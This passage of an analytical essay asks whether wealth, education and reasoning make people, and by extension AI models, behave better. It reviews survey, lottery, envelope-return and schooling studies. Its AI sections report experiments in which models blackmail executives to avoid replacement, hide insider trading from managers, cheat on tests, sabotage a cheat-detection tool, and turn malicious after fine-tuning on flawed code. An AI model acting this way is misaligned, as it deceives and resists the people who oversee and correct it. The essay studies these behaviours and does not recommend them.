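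*Changing Mass Priorities* argues that some of the attitudes measured in these surveys are as stable at the country level as standard social statistics, which would make them stable enough to help explain something as lasting as a political system. A harder problem than instability is that the questions measure priorities, and someone who cares more about free speech than about prices is not necessarily kinder. Inglehart and Welzel's wider index of self-expression values comes closer to measuring kindness, since it includes trust in other people and tolerance of homosexuality, but it still relies on what people tell an interviewer.

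### Do values come first or last?

Inglehart and Welzel argue that security changes people's values and that the new values then produce democracy. Critics have mostly attacked the second claim, and Dahlum and Knutsen's critique is the most thorough.

They started by reproducing the original finding. Across 58 countries, those with stronger self-expression values in the early 1990s were more democratic seven years later. But between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, changes in values had a slightly negative correlation (−0.25) with changes in democracy. South Africa, Taiwan and Slovakia became much more democratic while their people's values stayed about the same. Among countries that scored below the median on self-expression values, 80% of regime changes between two rounds of the survey were towards democracy, which would be surprising if democracy depended on such values.

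When Dahlum and Knutsen then used fixed effects, the estimated effect of values on democracy became too small to distinguish from zero. They also tried a method that is better at detecting slow changes, which fixed effects can miss. Other researchers had used this method to recover an effect of income, but Dahlum and Knutsen again found no effect of values. When they tested the reverse, a country's accumulated experience of democracy did predict its people's values. West Germany illustrates how this might happen. The Allies imposed democracy on it after the war, and in 1959–60 only 19% of its people thought that most people could be trusted. By 2013, the figure for Germany was 45%.

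The study's weak point is its data on values. The surveys took place in only five rounds between 1981 and 2009, and many countries missed some rounds. Dahlum and Knutsen used a statistical model to fill in the missing years. The model reproduced known data accurately, but filled-in data are little help in determining whether a country's values shifted a few years before or after its regime did.

Defenders of the theory replied that the method did not suit the subject. In their view, values rise slowly under an unchanged regime, and tension builds until the regime gives way all at once, as pressure builds before an earthquake. A regression that tests whether each small rise in values is followed by slightly more democracy would miss this. Dahlum and Knutsen defended their use of such data in *What Counts as Evidence* (2017). The earthquake account is plausible, and it resembles Treisman's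 finding that development has most effect when a dictator leaves. But it is hard to test, because if a dictatorship with modern values survives for decades, defenders can always say that pressure is still building. To be testable, the account has to predict which dictatorships will fall. These should be the ones where people's values are furthest ahead of their institutions, but the low-scoring countries that became democratic do not fit that pattern well.

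The question about AI depends more on the first link, from security to values. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, suggest that even this link may run the other way, from values to security. They used survey data to reconstruct how values changed during the twentieth century and compared these changes with records of growth, schooling and democracy. Two cultural factors, secular-rationality and cosmopolitanism (roughly, openness to different kinds of people), predicted later increases in all three, none of which predicted later changes in the cultural factors.

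If tolerance makes countries rich, then we can learn little from rich countries about what wealth does to people. But any reconstruction of past values from old people's answers, like Welzel's, has to assume that those answers still reflect their youth. The researcher must also decide which year to assign the values to. People born in 1930 may have formed their values in the 1930s or in the late 1940s, and moving the date by ten or fifteen years could change whether the values or the growth appear to have come first.

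The theory faces a different problem outside the West, because if security has the same effect everywhere, countries should become more alike as they grow rich. World Values Survey answers from 76 countries show that values moved apart between 1981 and 2022, with the widest gaps opening over tolerance and obedience. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

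Inglehart could explain Pakistan's case because the country stayed poor, but Hong Kong's is harder to explain. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head roughly doubled in both Hong Kong and Canada, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Acceptance rose in both places, as the theory predicts, but the gap between them grew by half.

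Some of this may be a delayed effect, since many older people in Hong Kong grew up poor. Hong Kong's return to China in 1997 may also have affected people's values. Wealth is still one of the best predictors of which countries share similar values. But the same rise in income seems to have had different effects on people with different traditions, which suggests that security does more to bring out values a culture already holds than to create new ones.

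### Lottery winners and a Cherokee casino

Studies of individuals can avoid many of these problems, and a lottery is a natural experiment in wealth. In a 2006 study of American lottery winners, Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and perhaps to redistribution in general. Their wider opinions about inequality and the role of government hardly varied with the size of the prize.

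In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014), Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British people before and after they won money in a lottery. Winners tended to switch towards the Conservatives and become less egalitarian, and the shift was greater after larger wins.

The direction of the lottery winners' shift fits poorly with the idea that wealth softens people, since they seem to have adopted opinions that suited their new interests. But opposing a tax is not the same as being unkind, and many generous people vote Conservative. The winners were also adults, and Inglehart never expected money gained in middle age to override values formed in childhood. The lottery studies test only the scarcity hypothesis, on people in rich countries, most of whom already had enough to live on.

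A better test would give money to families with children. Something close to this happened in North Carolina in the 1990s, when the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino and began to share the profits among its members, regardless of income. Researchers were already following a group of local children, some Cherokee and some not. The economist Randall Akee and his colleagues reported in 2018 that the payments reduced emotional and behavioural problems and made the children more agreeable and conscientious as teenagers. The children who started with the most difficulties gained the most. The study covers only one community, and being agreeable is not the same as being tolerant, but it is better evidence than the lottery studies that security early in life can improve character.

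### Are the rich less ethical?

Some psychologists have argued that wealth makes people worse. In 2012, Paul Piff and his colleagues published studies in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. In the best-known one, drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to break traffic laws.

The finding has not held up well. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) reports that two attempts to replicate results from the 2012 paper failed, and that most later studies have found that people of higher status behave better, if anything. The traffic study is also flawed. A fine matters less to a rich driver, so rich and poor drivers with the same respect for the law would behave differently.

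The same flaw affects much of the evidence on either side. *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the example of American households, whose relative generosity depends on how it is measured. About 91% of those with incomes above $200,000 give to charity, compared with 30% of those below $15,000. But among those who give, poor households give 3.6% of their income and rich households 1.8%.

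Their experiment used an act that is about equally easy for rich and poor people. They chose 180 very rich households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. They wore the mail company's uniform and put an envelope addressed to somebody else into each household's mailbox. The paper was thin enough for anyone to read the card inside, from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, and see a gift of €5 or €20. The gift was cash in half the envelopes and, in the rest, a bank transfer card that only Joost could use, so a household gained nothing by keeping the card. Returning the envelope took about three minutes.

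In another version, a university sent households a letter promising them €20 for posting an enclosed envelope, to test whether poor households found it harder to post things.

| Contents of the envelope | Rich households that posted it | Poor households that posted it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for Joost | 77% | 28% |
| Transfer card for Joost | 86% | 48% |
| University envelope, €20 for posting it | 69% | 60% |

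Rich households returned far more of Joost's envelopes. They were also more likely to post an envelope for his benefit than for their own, while the reverse was true of poor households. Andreoni and his colleagues ruled out several mundane explanations. They posted 85 envelopes to Joost themselves to check whether postal workers were stealing the money, and 84 arrived intact. Most poor people they surveyed checked their mail daily and knew how to return a letter. When a new card made clear that Joost was poor too, poor households returned about the same share of envelopes.

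The timing of the returns suggests an explanation. Poor households returned fewer transfer cards the longer it had been since they were last paid, while rich households showed no such decline. In the 2017 paper, Andreoni and colleagues used this pattern to separate goodwill from financial strain. In their model, a household returns a transfer card if

$$\alpha - p(w+1) > 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is the household's goodwill, $p$ is the strain each week adds, and $w$ is the number of weeks since payment. For cash, the model also subtracts $n$, the benefit of keeping the money minus any guilt.

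The estimates imply that poor households would return 66% of the transfer cards in the week they were paid but 17% three weeks later. With no strain, poor households would return 80% and rich ones 78%. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that the two groups were equally altruistic and differed mainly in how much money they had.

That conclusion goes further than the data. No household in the experiment had zero strain in the model, because the researchers counted even the week of payment as one week of strain. In that week, the rich were still ahead, 82% to 66%. The researchers get equality only by extending the trend to zero strain, which they never observed. The margin of error on the difference in goodwill is also wide enough to include the whole gap from the week of payment.

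The published 2021 version does not repeat the claim that rich and poor are equally altruistic. After adjusting for the time since payday and the distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found a 31-percentage-point gap for the transfer cards, and they say their data can't identify the reason. The study did not randomly assign wealth to households. The rich households were older and larger, and conscientious people may be more likely both to become rich and to return letters.

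Even so, a household's basic character doesn't change between the week before payday and the week after, so at least some of the difference in conduct came from pressure that stopped people from acting on the goodwill they had. Wealth can therefore make people behave better without giving them better values.

### An agent that can have enough

In all of these accounts, security works by freeing people to act on something they already care about. A small model makes the conditions clearer. Suppose a person has income $W$ and spends $x$ on safety and $y$ on helping others, to get as much as possible of

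$$U = 3\min(x, 10) + y, \qquad x + y = W$$

Suppose a person values each unit spent on their own safety at 3 until they have 10 units, and at nothing after that. They always value each unit spent on others at 1. With an income of 8, they spend everything on safety and look selfish. With an income of 30, they spend 10 on safety and 20 on other people. Their values are the same in both cases, though an observer might conclude that wealth had changed them.

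The mechanism needs both an urgent want that can be satisfied and a kinder, less urgent one. If we remove the ceiling and make safety worth 3 per unit without limit, the person spends all 30 units on safety, and would do the same with 30 million. If we keep the ceiling but remove $y$, the person has 20 units to spare but no wish to help anyone with them.

Inglehart compares the scarcity hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. That principle alone is not enough. Take an agent that maximizes

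$$U = 0.9\ln x + 0.1\ln y$$

Additional safety and additional help to others both become less valuable to this agent as it gets more of them, and it spends 90% of its income on safety however rich it becomes. Wealth shifts a larger share of spending toward helping others only if the value of additional safety falls faster than the value of additional help. That seems to be true of most people, since there is a limit to how much anyone can eat.

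An AI system might have no such limit. Bostrom's paperclip maker is the extreme case, because it values each new paperclip as much as the last. Greater capability gives it more resources, and it uses them all to make paperclips. Setting a finite target may not solve the problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that an AI whose goal was to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had succeeded, so it might keep using resources to recount them.

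Unlike the paperclip maker, today's language models usually finish a task and stop, and their training text is full of human wants, including kind ones. But developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for higher scores on its tasks. It is uncertain whether this gives a model lasting goals, and whether those goals have ceilings. That depends on how the developer designs the training, so a smarter model doesn't get ceilings automatically.

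Capability isn't the same as security either, as the Russian case suggests. A stronger model is no safer from being shut down or retrained than a weaker one, and companies replace their best models every few months. It is also unclear whether models can feel insecure, but some do behave worse under threat. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 leading models control of email accounts in simulated companies. Models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they learned that an executive planned to replace them, or that the company's goals conflicted with their own. They did not in a control version with neither the threat nor the conflict. The parallel with the envelopes is loose, but in both cases pressure made conduct worse without changing the underlying agent.

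If a model did want security, greater capability could make it more dangerous. Europeans after World War II got their security from economic growth and welfare states, without having to seize it. An AI that wanted to ensure its own survival might have to evade its developers' control, and a more capable AI would be better at that.

### Do early dispositions last?

The socialisation hypothesis has a closer parallel in AI, because pretraining is a language model's formative period. If models resemble Inglehart's cohorts, the values they absorb during pretraining should persist even when developers try to correct them in post-training.

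Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how the training text portrayed AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. Because the researchers changed the text and kept the model the same size, the effect can't be due to capability. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers measured what they said they would do in described situations.

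Later training can also wear off. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Jiaming Ji and colleagues gave models new behaviour through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, and then trained them a little further on different data. The models quickly lost the new behaviour and moved back towards what they had learned in pretraining. Similarly, Inglehart's cohorts became more materialist in a recession and returned to their earlier values afterwards. Larger models, and those with more pretraining, reverted more strongly. If this holds for the largest systems, more capable models will keep more of their early dispositions, good or bad.

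But pretraining corresponds only partly to childhood. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Mehar Bhatia and colleagues recorded models' positions on contested questions at each stage of post-training. The models mostly acquired their positions after pretraining, in the first stage of post-training, when they learned to imitate example answers. The next stage, in which they learned from people's preferences between answers, rarely changed those positions much.

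Some late changes are also larger than any in the cohort data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, about a fifth of the model's answers to selected questions unrelated to code were malicious or power-seeking.

So early dispositions can persist in models, though less reliably than in people. The rest of Inglehart's mechanism is missing, because pretraining has no equivalent of a secure or insecure childhood. The experiments changed the model's behaviour by changing the content of the pretraining text. A larger model learns more from the same text than a smaller one, without having had a safer upbringing.

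## Education: does schooling improve values, or does its content?

In rich countries, graduates are more tolerant than people who left school early, and the gap is especially wide on immigration. MIDEM's *More educated more pro immigration* (2025), a policy paper from a research centre in Dresden, notes that some scholars and policymakers recommend expanding education for this reason. Schooling also seems to resemble the training of an AI model more than any other human experience does. If learning itself makes people kinder, a model that has learned more might be kinder too.

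The gap has at least three possible explanations. The first is selection, meaning that tolerant teenagers may be more likely to go to university. The second is that learning may change people's minds, for example by making them better at seeing through stereotypes. The third is that schools may produce tolerance because they teach it, and would produce different values if they taught those instead. Only the second explanation would directly support the hopeful claim about AI.

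### Before and after the degree

Lancee and Sarrasin (2015), in *Educated Preferences or Selection Effects?*, studied 4,339 Swiss-born citizens aged 13 to 30, using a survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1999 to 2011. Each year the interviewers asked whether Switzerland should offer foreigners the same opportunities as the Swiss, or offer the Swiss better ones. People favoured better opportunities for the Swiss in 28% of the interviews.

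The researchers estimated the effect of education by comparing different people with one another and by comparing each person with themselves in other years. Between people, a university graduate's odds of favouring the Swiss were 0.083 times those of someone with primary education. Within people, the figure was 0.610. If someone with primary education has an even chance of favouring the Swiss, the comparison between people implies that a similar graduate has an 8% chance, while the comparison within people implies 38%. The margin of error on the second figure runs from about 26% to 51%, so university may have no effect or a fairly large one, but it can't account for most of the gap. Future graduates already differed from their classmates in their teens.

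Lancee and Sarrasin conclude that the gap is mostly due to selection. But when they separated finishing a degree from starting a job, the degree roughly halved the odds of favouring the Swiss, and starting work more than tripled them. University may have made students more tolerant for a few years, until they had to compete for jobs. The study also measured education by the highest level each person had completed, so any change during the student years counts as a difference that existed before the degree. And it can't detect any effect of primary school, because its data start at age 13.

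Elizabeth Simon's *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (2022) used British surveys from 1994 to 2020 to compare siblings, who share parents, a neighbourhood and much else. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes her conclusion that the link between university study and liberal cultural attitudes is "almost entirely spurious", because liberals are more likely to enrol. But if a student persuades her brother of liberal opinions she picked up at university, the gap between them shrinks and the comparison misses part of university's effect.

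### Schooling by law and by exam

Natural experiments provide stronger evidence that schooling itself changes values. In *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, Cavaille and Marshall (2018) studied six reforms that raised the school-leaving age in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. People whom the law kept in school for at least another year were less hostile to immigration later in life and less likely to feel close to far-right parties. Self-selection can't explain this, because these pupils would have left school if the law had let them.

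This need not contradict the Swiss result. The reforms affected people who would otherwise have left school in their mid-teens, whereas the Swiss data on graduates concern people who chose to study into their twenties. An extra year of secondary school may matter more to someone who would have had little schooling. It may also matter regardless of what is taught, because it can lead to a more secure job and so to less worry about competition from immigrants.

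Money can also push people's politics in another direction. Marshall (2015), in *Education and Voting Conservative*, examined a British reform that made almost half the population stay at school for at least another year. Each additional year of late high school raised the chance of voting Conservative in later life by 12 percentage points. Voting Conservative is not a sign of bad values, but the result counts against the idea that schooling moves people steadily towards one modern set of opinions.

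Some of the best evidence on the effects of university comes from Romania, where students need an average of 6 out of 10 in their final school exam to qualify. Someone who scores 5.9 is very similar to someone who scores 6.1, but only the second can go to university. Apfeld, Coman and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Education and Cultural Liberalism*, compared people on either side of the line. They had to use exams from 2015 onwards, because in earlier years suspiciously many students had just passed. Head teachers, whose evaluations depended on pass rates, had been giving the examiners dinners and presents.

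Passing did not settle who went to university. Among people with scores between 5.8 and 6.2, 86% of those who passed attended, and so did 21% of those who failed. The researchers therefore had to scale up any difference they found:

$$\text{effect of attending} = \frac{\text{difference in attitudes at the cutoff}}{\text{difference in attendance at the cutoff}}$$

Attendance differs by about 0.65, so a gap of 0.35 points in attitudes would mean that university changed attitudes by about 0.54 points (0.35 ÷ 0.65). This estimate applies only to people whose exam result decided whether they attended, roughly two-thirds of the sample.

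Attending university made students more liberal on a combined index of cultural questions such as sexuality, divorce and religion. It also led them to prefer parties that were, on average, 0.54 points more liberal on a 10-point cultural scale, with a margin of error from 0.19 to 1.09. This is a modest effect, a little over a quarter of the standard deviation. *Findings* (Apfeld, Coman and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of a later book, reports liberal effects on subjects from democracy to obeying the law. The exception was party preferences on economic issues, where the researchers found no liberal shift and possibly a small conservative one that was not statistically significant.

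If lectures made students more liberal, students of the humanities and social sciences would probably change more than students of the natural sciences. The researchers found no such difference in party preferences, and no sign that extra years at university added to the change. These comparisons used small groups and could easily have missed a difference, but students may have become more liberal mainly because of their fellow students.

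### A scholarship for Kenyan girls

A randomized trial in western Kenya tested the effects of education. In 2001 a Dutch charity chose 34 primary schools by lot and offered scholarships to the girls there who scored in the top 15% on an exam. Another 35 schools were the control group. Winners received about $38 over two years, when the average Kenyan income was roughly $400 a year. Friedman, Kremer and colleagues (2016), in *Education as Liberation?*, surveyed 1,387 of the girls four to five years later, when they were 17 to 21.

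The competition had raised learning throughout the schools, including among girls with little chance of winning. Test scores were still 0.21 standard deviations higher, and 39% of the girls had attended some secondary school, compared with 30% in the control group. The main effects on attitudes also appeared among the girls who were unlikely to win, which suggests that these effects came more from learning than from the money or the honour.

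| Outcome | Control group | Change due to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that men may beat wives and children who misbehave (0 to 1) | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| In a marriage that parents helped to arrange | 4.2% | −2.4 points |
| Satisfaction with Kenya's democracy (0 to 1) | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Support for democracy as a system (seven questions) | – | No detectable change |
| Ethnic group less than "very important" to them | 11% | −3.3 points |
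| Violence is sometimes necessary for a just cause in politics | 23% | +5.9 points |

Modernization theorists would welcome the first two results more than the rest, though the fall in arranged marriages is only marginally significant. The girls knew more about politics and were less deferential, but they were no more supportive of democracy, no more trusting and no more likely to plan to vote. If anything, they felt more attached to their own ethnic group, though that change is clear only when the researchers leave out interviews from an election year. They were also more willing to accept political violence. Friedman and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it weakens when they account for how strongly each girl held her view.

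They think education made the girls less willing to accept authority, and that this explains both their rejection of beatings at home and their greater tolerance of violence in politics. In a country with responsive politics, the same change might have led the girls to vote and organize, but they saw little chance of changing anything that way.

The trial also shows that selection can hide an effect as well as create one. Kenyan schools were strict, with caning and rote learning, and a girl who resented authority was likelier to leave. Suppose her acceptance of authority as an adult, $R_1$, equals her acceptance as a child, $R_0$, plus an effect $\gamma$ for each unit of learning $H$. A researcher who just compares girls with more and less learning will find

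$$\gamma + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_0, H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

The fraction is positive if obedient children stay in school longer. In the control group, girls with test scores one standard deviation higher were only 0.18 standard deviations less satisfied with the authorities. The researchers estimated $\gamma$ by dividing the programme's effect on satisfaction by its effect on test scores, which gives −0.239/0.208, or about −1.15. In their model, selection had hidden most of the effect. This estimate is very imprecise, ranging from about −2.1 to −0.2, and it assumes that the programme changed attitudes only through learning. But the direction of the selection error is plausible, and opposite to that in Switzerland.

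Overall, schooling does seem to change people. In Europe the effect is smaller than the raw gap between more and less educated people, and in Kenya it is perhaps larger. The changes have no single moral direction. They include more tolerance of immigrants and possibly of riots, more Conservative votes, and less acceptance of wife-beating.

### Changing the textbooks

All of these studies varied the amount of schooling. To see whether its content matters, a researcher needs pupils who spend the same time at school but learn different things. Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new high-school textbooks with the stated aim of shaping young people's political views. Provinces adopted the books in different years. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2014), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had used the old books and some the new.

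The staggered introduction let the researchers separate the effect of the new textbooks from everything else that was changing in China. Suppose trust in officials rises from 50 to 58 between two successive year groups in a province that switches textbooks, and from 50 to 53 in a province that doesn't. The 3-point rise reflects whatever was affecting students everywhere, so the textbooks account for the other 5 points. This method, called *difference in differences*, works as long as trust would have risen equally in both provinces without the reform.

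The new curriculum often changed students' views in the way the government intended. Cantoni and colleagues report that students who had used it trusted officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and had different views about democracy in China. These students were among the most able in the country, so high ability did not prevent the textbooks from influencing them. The evidence on behaviour was mixed, however. Some students may have learned which answers were expected without coming to believe them, just as a model can learn which answers testers want.

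The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that European and Latin American states built mass primary schooling largely to make the population obedient. Rulers tended to expand it after civil wars and uprisings frightened them, usually well before their countries became democratic. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the government expanded primary schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. If Paglayan is right, Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that schooling had no effect on democracy is less surprising, because much of that schooling was meant to teach obedience.

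Paglayan's evidence mainly concerns what rulers intended, but the Kenyan girls show that pupils may learn something else. They became less obedient at schools that demanded obedience, and their ethnic loyalties, if anything, grew stronger despite textbooks that taught national unity. Content can set the direction of change, but a curriculum's effect may differ from its stated aim. Pupils also learn from how teachers treat them and from what they see outside school.

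### What a model learns from human writing

AI developers have far more control over content than any ministry of education. A Kenyan schoolgirl could judge what her teachers said against her own interests and what she already knew from her family and village. A language model starts from random numbers, and everything it can do comes from its design and training.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text (strictly, the next word or piece of a word). If it gave probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next, its penalty is

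$$-\ln p$$

and the training process adjusts the model to make the average penalty smaller. Take a story in which Tom returns a lost wallet and his mother is "proud". A model that gave "proud" a probability of 5% has a penalty of 3.0, and one that gave it 50% has a penalty of 0.7. A model therefore predicts better if it has picked up what mothers think of honesty. Over trillions of words it absorbs an enormous amount of moral knowledge, along with habits of writing, since most authors are polite and try to make sense.

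But pretraining penalizes a model in the same way when it fails to predict how a swindler in a story charms a widow out of her savings. It therefore rewards a model for being able to continue the words of good and bad characters alike, and a more capable model does both better. Post-training then makes the helpful assistant the model's usual character.

Before language models, researchers had good reason to worry that an AI might never even learn what human values are. Transformer gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. It far surpassed human players, and nothing in its training could have taught it anything about human values. It is an imperfect comparison with language models because Go is such a narrow skill, but it shows that a system can become extremely capable at something without any moral education.

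### Alignment by default

Some researchers think that AI models learn most of what they need for alignment from human writing. John Wentworth made an early version of this argument in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. Networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal representation of "tree" because the concept summarizes a lot of useful information. Wentworth thought there was perhaps a 70% chance that they would form a similarly simple representation of human values. If they did, developers would only have to train the model to act on it.

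He gave that next step a 10–20% chance, which puts the whole path at around 10%. He was doubtful because of the feedback developers would use. People's ratings of a model's answers are a rough guide to what they value, and they include mistakes, such as approving of a wrong but persuasive answer. A model can score well by being good, or by learning to please the raters, including where they are mistaken. Wentworth hoped the ratings would be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to work out how the raters went wrong. It isn't clear that any ratings meet both conditions, and a more capable model would be better at working out the errors. On this argument, greater capability improves a model's knowledge of human values but also makes it easier to satisfy raters without acting on those values.

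By November 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso was much more confident, arguing that alignment with developers' intentions was basically happening already. Many people had expected reinforcement learning to produce strange and dangerous goals, but as developers applied more of it, models seemed to him only to get better at doing what developers wanted. He told Transformer that pretraining on human data gives "something that… understands human values fairly innately now", and he thought a fairly small amount of later training was enough to make models act on that understanding. The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

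One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment by Apollo Research in which a model acting as a stock trader committed insider trading and then hid it from its managers. He points out that the managers had put the model under pressure and seemed to be hinting that it should break the law. Such conduct almost disappeared when the researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged it, and rose to nearly 100% when the added instructions strongly encouraged it.

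This is good evidence that the model was following its instructions, but much weaker evidence that it had good values. A trader with good values wouldn't break the law every time the boss asked. Garriga-Alonso's claim is mostly about obedience to developers' intentions, and an obedient model can behave only as well as its developers intend. Rulers who built schools to produce obedience were likewise relying on obedient people to carry out their rulers' intentions, good or bad.

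Readers of his essay also disputed the facts. One described ChatGPT inventing quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read. Others called this a failure of reliability rather than a lie, and Garriga-Alonso accepted it as a small point against his view. Another reader cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks that could not be done honestly. The model cheated about 35% of the time, although the instructions asked it to report the problem and not to cheat. The frequent lying in the MASK tests is also hard to reconcile with his optimism, though those models are older.

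The more basic objection is that present alignment methods may not work on future systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's efforts to find weaknesses in its alignment methods, told Transformer that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well present methods will work there. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Human text contains examples of how to treat a neighbour or a customer, but few of how an agent much more capable than everybody else should treat them. The closest examples, such as kings and conquerors, aren't encouraging.

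### Bad lessons that spread

A little bad teaching can undo a model's good conduct, which suggests that this conduct is not a firm product of the model's intelligence. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples mentioned ethics or AI, yet afterwards the model sometimes recommended dangerous actions to its users or said that AI should enslave humanity.

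Their controls are the most informative part of the experiment:

| What the training examples contained | Malicious or power-seeking answers to eight selected questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, given without warning to someone who wanted help | About 20% |
| Sound code | Almost none |
| Flawed code, given to someone who asked for it for a security class | Almost none |

The first and last groups of examples contained the same code and differed only in what the user had asked for, which determined whether the assistant was betraying somebody. The most natural explanation is that training on the examples of betrayal strengthened a general tendency to write as a malicious character would, because that tendency fits those examples, whereas the class exercise gave the assistant no reason to write that way.

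Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was normally strongest when a model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave badly, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved its behaviour. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour. Because these experiments changed the model itself, they are better evidence about the mechanism than any comparison of models' answers.

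Even developers who would never train a model on sabotaged code reward models for solving programming tasks, and a model may find ways to cheat. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

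They then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the same act affected the model's general conduct differently when it no longer implied dishonesty. Something similar may have happened in Kenya, where a strict school seems to have taught its pupils something that wasn't in the textbook.

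The evidence on whether more capable models are more vulnerable is mixed. GPT-4o mini, which is smaller than GPT-4o, showed hardly any of the effect after training on the flawed code. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice and other plainly harmful recommendations. Perhaps a weak model can recognize terrible medical advice but not a subtle security flaw. If so, greater capability lets a model learn from subtler examples but doesn't make it easier to corrupt in general.

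These experiments can also be read hopefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, called the original finding possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If bad coding and bad morals are connected inside a model, different kinds of good conduct probably are too, and training a model to be honest in one area might make it better in others. That would make the general alignment factor that Petrova and Burden found easier to explain, and it would mean that developers don't have to teach every virtue separately.

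### Capability or curriculum

In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, a small amount of content made models that started with the same capability behave very differently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models of the same size behaved differently after training on different stories about AI. Neither experiment varied capability, so they don't rule out that it has an effect. But they show that content can change conduct a great deal while capability stays about the same, which is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence alone makes a model good.

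Capability probably matters in another way, by changing how much a model learns from its lessons. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI tested how well language models of different sizes resisted deliberate attacks. Without specific safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. With such training, they needed fewer examples to improve. A simple way to express this is

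$$\text{change in conduct} = k \times q$$

where $k$ is how readily the model learns and $q$ is the moral quality of what it learns, positive or negative. Raising $k$ makes a well-taught model better and a badly taught one worse. The formula is only a sketch, and in practice $q$ is hard to know in advance, because a model may draw a lesson that its developers never intended.

The hopeful claim therefore depends on $q$ being positive. It may usually be, since people on the whole favour honesty and condemn cruelty in what they write, and most developers want well-behaved products. More capable models would then tend to behave better, and Aaronson could point to a real correlation. But a developer could reverse that correlation by changing the training data, as China's government changed its students' opinions with new textbooks without making the students less intelligent.

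## Reasoning: does thinking better lead to acting better?

A good enough reasoner might not need good teachers, because it could work out for itself where bad ones were wrong. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina, where nearly every respectable adult defended slavery, and they became two of the best-known abolitionists in the United States. If AI models can do the same, bad lessons in their training will matter less as the models get smarter.

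For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. A more capable agent also reasons better about morality.
2. Better moral reasoning leads it to truer moral beliefs.
3. Those beliefs motivate it.
4. The motivation is strong enough to change what it does, even when it also wants other things.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link held for 70% of agents, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 24% (0.7⁴).

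### The moral Flynn effect

During the twentieth century, intelligence test scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that an average teenager of his day would have scored 130 by the standards of 1910, higher than 98% of people then. The biggest gains were in abstract skills such as analogies and pattern matching, according to Big Think.

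Pinker suggested that there might also be a *moral* Flynn effect. People who are used to abstract reasoning find it easier to step outside their own position and think in general terms, which makes it harder to defend special treatment for their own group. But an argument that starts from a hypothetical can't persuade someone who refuses to consider it. Flynn and his brother once asked their father, born in 1885, how he would feel if he woke up one morning and was black. Their father said it was the dumbest thing he had ever heard, because nobody had ever woken up black.

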